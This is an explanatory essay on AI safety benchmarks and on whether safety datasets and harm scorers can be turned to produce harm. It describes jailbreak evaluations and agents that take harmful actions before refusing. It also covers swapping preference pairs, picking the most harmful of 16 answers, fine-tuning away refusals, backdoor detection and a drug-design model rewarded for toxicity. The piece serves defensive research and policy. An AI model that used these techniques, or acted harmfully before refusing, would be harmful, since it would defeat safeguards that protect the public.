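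Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader measure on 1 December. The company's Safety Index combines five evaluations, including one that uses common jailbreak techniques. It gives models harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm, then combines the share of harmful requests refused, $R$, with the share of harmless ones answered, $C$. Refusals count for more. If the combination is a simple weighted average, the score is

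$$S = wR + (1-w)C,$$

with $w$ above one half.

In the political experiment, the harmless pair data would improve the score for most choices of the weight $w$. It lowered $R$ by about 0.04 and raised $C$ by about 0.29, so the score would rise unless $w$ was above 0.87. A model that refused everything would have an $R$ of 1 and a $C$ of 0, so its score would be $w$.

The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out manipulation, bias and other subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model handles clear cases sensibly, but weaker evidence that it handles finer distinctions well, such as the one between political information and propaganda.

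The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models locally without separate safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined user could do with each, but it also means that a gap between the two groups may come from classifiers and other safeguards as well as from how the models were trained.

Other current measurements cover only harmful requests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. Both rates are low, but without a matching figure for harmless chemistry questions, they don't show how often the models refused students and chemists.

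Open-weight models vary much more when they work as agents. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each to 15 models five times, in an environment cut off from the internet. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Rates ranged from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Over five tries at the same request, the average rose to 28.8%.

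The models helped with fraud more often (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%), which may be because a scam message looks more like ordinary writing. They complied in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, such as running a command, and in only 2.1% of those that began with text. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. A safety grader that reads only an agent's final answer could therefore give full marks to a run in which the model had already done part of the harm.

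## Whether safety data can be turned to produce harm

The evidence so far concerns the model that a developer trains on harmful examples. But if the examples leak or the developer publishes them, someone else can use them to train a different model to produce harm. A set of harmful answers marked "avoid" teaches that model harm if the person training it reverses or ignores the mark. How much this would help an attacker depends on what the answers contain and how easily the attacker could get the same thing elsewhere.

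### Reversing the labels

Preference pairs are the simplest case, because an attacker can reuse them by swapping the two answers in every pair. Let $m$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which grows as training favours the refusal over the harmful answer. Refusal training minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, while training on the swapped pairs minimises $-\log\sigma(-m)$. At the start $m$ is 0, so the two versions push the model equally hard in opposite directions. An attacker could also fine-tune on the harmful answers alone, which avoids the problem of lost probability going to the wrong answers.

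Anthropic collected some of its early safety labels by asking people to choose the more harmful of two answers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers attack chatbots in conversation and make this choice at each turn. The researchers then trained a preference model to predict which answer the workers had found less harmful.

A preference model like this scores any answer for harmlessness, and a developer can use the score without retraining the chatbot. One safeguard that Ganguli and colleagues tested had the chatbot write 16 answers and kept the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. Chatbots with this safeguard were harder to attack than those with the others, though often because they became evasive. An attacker with the same preference model could keep the most harmful answer instead.

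Suppose each answer independently has a probability $p$ of being harmful, and the score always ranks answers correctly. Then the answer ranked least harmful out of 16 is harmful with probability $p^{16}$, and the one ranked most harmful is harmful with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$.

| One answer | Least harmful of 16 | Most harmful of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | Practically 0% | 15% |
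| 5% | Practically 0% | 56% |
| 50% | 0.002% | Over 99.9% |

An accurate harm score can turn a model that rarely gives harmful answers into one that often does, if someone uses the score to pick the most harmful of 16 answers. But this only selects among answers the model can already write. If the model lacks the facts for a dangerous answer, its chance of writing one is close to zero, and picking from 16 attempts barely raises it.

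The score also has to reflect how dangerous an answer actually is. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for bombs or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure the workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. A preference model trained on such judgements learns how dangerous an answer looks, which is enough for finding insults but not a recipe that works. Reviewers agreed only modestly even on whether an attack had succeeded (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement).

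### Safety datasets that train harmful models

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are public datasets that researchers built to make language models safer. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used harmful answers from both to deliberately train models to be harmful. They needed many such models to test whether an auditor could detect this kind of training from a model's weights alone.

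Researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mixtures of harmful answers and ordinary tasks, with 100 examples in each mixture. They also trained matched pairs of models on the same harmful requests in the same order. One model in each pair learned the harmful answers, and the other learned stock refusals from a list of eight.

The two kinds of training changed the weights in different ways. The researchers scored each model by comparing its weight changes with those of known harmful and harmless models. A randomly chosen harmful model scored higher than a randomly chosen refusing one 98.8% of the time. Models with higher scores also tended to have higher attack success rates, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.93.

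This is a clear case of safety data being used to train harmful models, but it is weak evidence that the datasets help anyone cause harm. The study measured compliance, and the models may already have contained all the information in the answers. An attacker who only wants to remove a model's refusals needs about 100 examples and could write them without a public dataset.

### A drug-discovery model run in reverse

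Reversing a score is more worrying when the score predicts a physical effect. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had built a program that designs potential drug molecules. Its scoring normally penalises designs that another model predicts will be toxic. After a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a security conference about how such technology could be misused, the company's researchers tried rewarding predicted toxicity instead.

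In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules with higher predicted toxicity than publicly known ones. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, reports these results in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a slide presentation that reproduces part of the team's 2022 paper.

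The toxicity model contained information from measurements of real effects, which the crowdworkers' labels lacked. The program could also propose enormous numbers of new designs, so the score could be used to select from far more options than 16 answers. Without the score, most of those designs would have been useless to an attacker.

Fabio Urbina, Ekins and their two co-authors called the result a computational proof of concept and wrote that they had been naive about how their work could be misused. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the paper as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. Hendrix's *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* reports that the team recommended more ethical training for science and computing students, and an industry code of conduct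 under which companies would secure their technology and prevent misuse. The team also briefed the White House science office. Co-author Filippa Lentzos said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the research could be a useful starting point for policy.

In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, remarking that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is a fair objection to the figure of 40,000, because an attacker who can't make a known weapon gains little from a list of new ones, and the list consists of predictions. It is a weaker objection to the general point, because the team repurposed a safety measure with very little work.

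The team left details of the method out of the published paper but made them available to reviewers. According to Ekins, the editor and reviewers then cut more. Ekins later said that publishing the paper had drawn attention to misuse, but still asked whether it should have been published.

### The case for sharing

Ganguli and colleagues published 38,961 red-team attacks, including the chatbots' answers, and listed their reasons for and against doing so. They accepted that people could use the data to train harmful models. They also worried about distressing readers, revealing personal information, attracting bad publicity and exposing weaknesses in systems already in use.

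The researchers published the data mainly so that others could study attacks, build classifiers and automate red-teaming. Few groups could have afforded to collect it themselves. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and the researchers estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. They also wanted to encourage openness, because companies have strong reasons to keep embarrassing findings to themselves.

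Most of the attacks were mild compared with requests for help with weapons. In a sample of 1,000, the most common subjects included discrimination, hate speech, violence and bullying. The researchers saw no attacks aimed at the models' ability to write code. The workers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful, so many of the transcripts contain no harmful answer that anyone could use.

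Keeping this material private would have done little to stop someone from training an abusive chatbot, because anyone can find millions of examples of insults on the web. Ganguli and colleagues mention GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher trained on public forum posts in 2022.

The study of training traces provides a newer argument for sharing safety data. To recognise harmful training, Bao and colleagues had to train reference models on harmful answers. References trained on one of the two public datasets worked well on models trained on the other. But on models with a hidden trigger for toxic answers, the method did worse than random guessing until the researchers added references for that kind of attack. Defenders who can't obtain realistic examples may therefore miss some attacks, and other researchers can't check a defence properly without the data behind it.

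Ganguli and colleagues decided that the benefits of releasing their dataset outweighed the risks, after consulting academics and representatives of three companies that had released language models. They were uncomfortable having made the choice largely on their own, and called for a neutral forum where developers could discuss such decisions. Their reasoning suits their dataset from 2021 and 2022, but it wouldn't justify releasing a current red team's successful pathogen-related attacks. They expected red-teaming to uncover worse harms as models improved.

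### Which collections would help an attacker

The argument about reversal is weaker when the harmful answers are insults, crude threats or vague criminal advice. Training on these mostly affects a model's willingness to produce harm, which is easy to change if its weights are public. The argument is also weaker when the answers come from an ordinary public model, because an attacker could usually remove that model's refusals and get similar answers. Refusals and harmless look-alikes carry even less risk, apart from any dangerous details in the requests.

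The concern that safety data can be turned to produce harm applies much more strongly to expert answers about weapons, especially if the developer has checked that they are correct. These answers can teach a model facts it lacks, and an attacker may have no other way to tell correct answers from plausible mistakes. Attack code that testers have run successfully and fraud scripts with a record of which ones fooled people raise a similar concern.

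The cost of a safety dataset is a rough guide to its value to an attacker only if the money paid for expertise. Anthropic's crowdworkers mainly supplied a large volume of examples. The spending on the WMDP datasets and tests paid for expert judgement about which biology is sensitive, which an attacker would find much harder to replace than the crowdworkers' examples.

Records of successful jailbreaks may teach a model nothing about weapons or fraud, but people can reuse their wording against a system that is already in use. This risk shrinks once the developer has fixed the weakness, so delaying publication can help. Delay helps much less with a correct answer about a pathogen, because the information remains accurate.

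Before sharing a collection, a developer could estimate the risk by running the earlier comparison on a public model that an attacker might start from. The developer would train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on answers without the harmful details.

### Ways of limiting access

One option between publishing everything and publishing nothing is to require registration. The WMDP team shares its collection of sensitive biology papers with people who register and apply for access. The *Deep Ignorance* team used that collection to build their filter, so registration still allowed useful defensive work. Registration discourages casual misuse and leaves a record of who has the data, but the WMDP team can't recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

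*Deep Ignorance* was stricter with its data, releasing the models and filtering code but not the documents the filter rejected. Other researchers can attack the models and check the main results without those documents. Withholding them gives only limited protection, because someone could run the filter and keep what it rejects. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics chips, which would stop a casual attacker but not a well-funded group.

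A third option is to publish harmful requests without their answers. This appears to remove much of the danger, since the matched models in the study of training traces learned to comply or refuse from the same requests, depending only on the answers. Researchers can use the requests alone to train refusals and measure attack success rates, but not to reproduce circuit breaking, train a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, or train a classifier that reads answers. Both researchers who need harmful answers and attackers would have to generate them themselves, which is easy for insults but may be hard for advanced biology.

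A model that scores harm can help an attacker even if the developer never releases its training data. Ekins recommends waiting lists and access through a hosted service, which would let the owner control who uses a model and how. A service could also limit how many designs or answers each user submits, which would hinder attackers because searching for harmful ones takes many attempts. These limits make sense for a model whose scores are based on laboratory measurements or expert judgement, but they would achieve little for a general safety classifier, since attackers can already download ones such as Llama Guard 3.

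### Material that the law forbids people to hold

Developers can't weigh benefits against risks in this way for child sexual abuse imagery. UK law already prohibits creating, possessing or distributing such images, including AI-generated ones, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A developer therefore can't collect them as rejected examples or share them with registered researchers.

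The argument about reversal applies very well to this material. The factsheet describes offenders training ordinary image models on large amounts of abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

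The ban has also made safety testing difficult. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explained that developers who test a model's safety by checking whether it will produce abuse images could be criminally liable for creating and possessing any it produces.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) addresses both problems. It creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition of a tool covers programs, electronic information and online services. The Act provides defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for the communications regulator, Ofcom. The government says the offence targets people who adapt models for abuse, not AI developers whose models others misuse.

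The Act lets a government minister permit relevant organisations to possess these tools for appropriate testing purposes, such as finding out what the models can do. When the government announced the plan, it named AI developers and child protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. In November 2025, a minister said in a House of Lords committee debate that the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's justice department wanted the testing defence to apply there too, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

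A developer can rely on the power to authorise testing only after the minister has granted permission. The Act became law in 2026, but the new offence did not take effect immediately, and in August the official online text still listed it as not in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police forces, also warns that parts of the Act depend on further regulations. A developer in the UK would therefore need to check the regulations and the exact terms of any permission before testing. The factsheet mentions testing a model's capabilities, but not training a model on the images that a test produces.

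Developers can still train a model to refuse written requests for abuse imagery, because this needs no images. They may also be able to screen data without holding the material. The UK's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files from police investigations. Border officers can check a device against it in about 15 seconds and receive an alert without seeing the images. A similar service could let developers find known abuse images in their training data, but it would miss new ones, including those an AI model has just generated.
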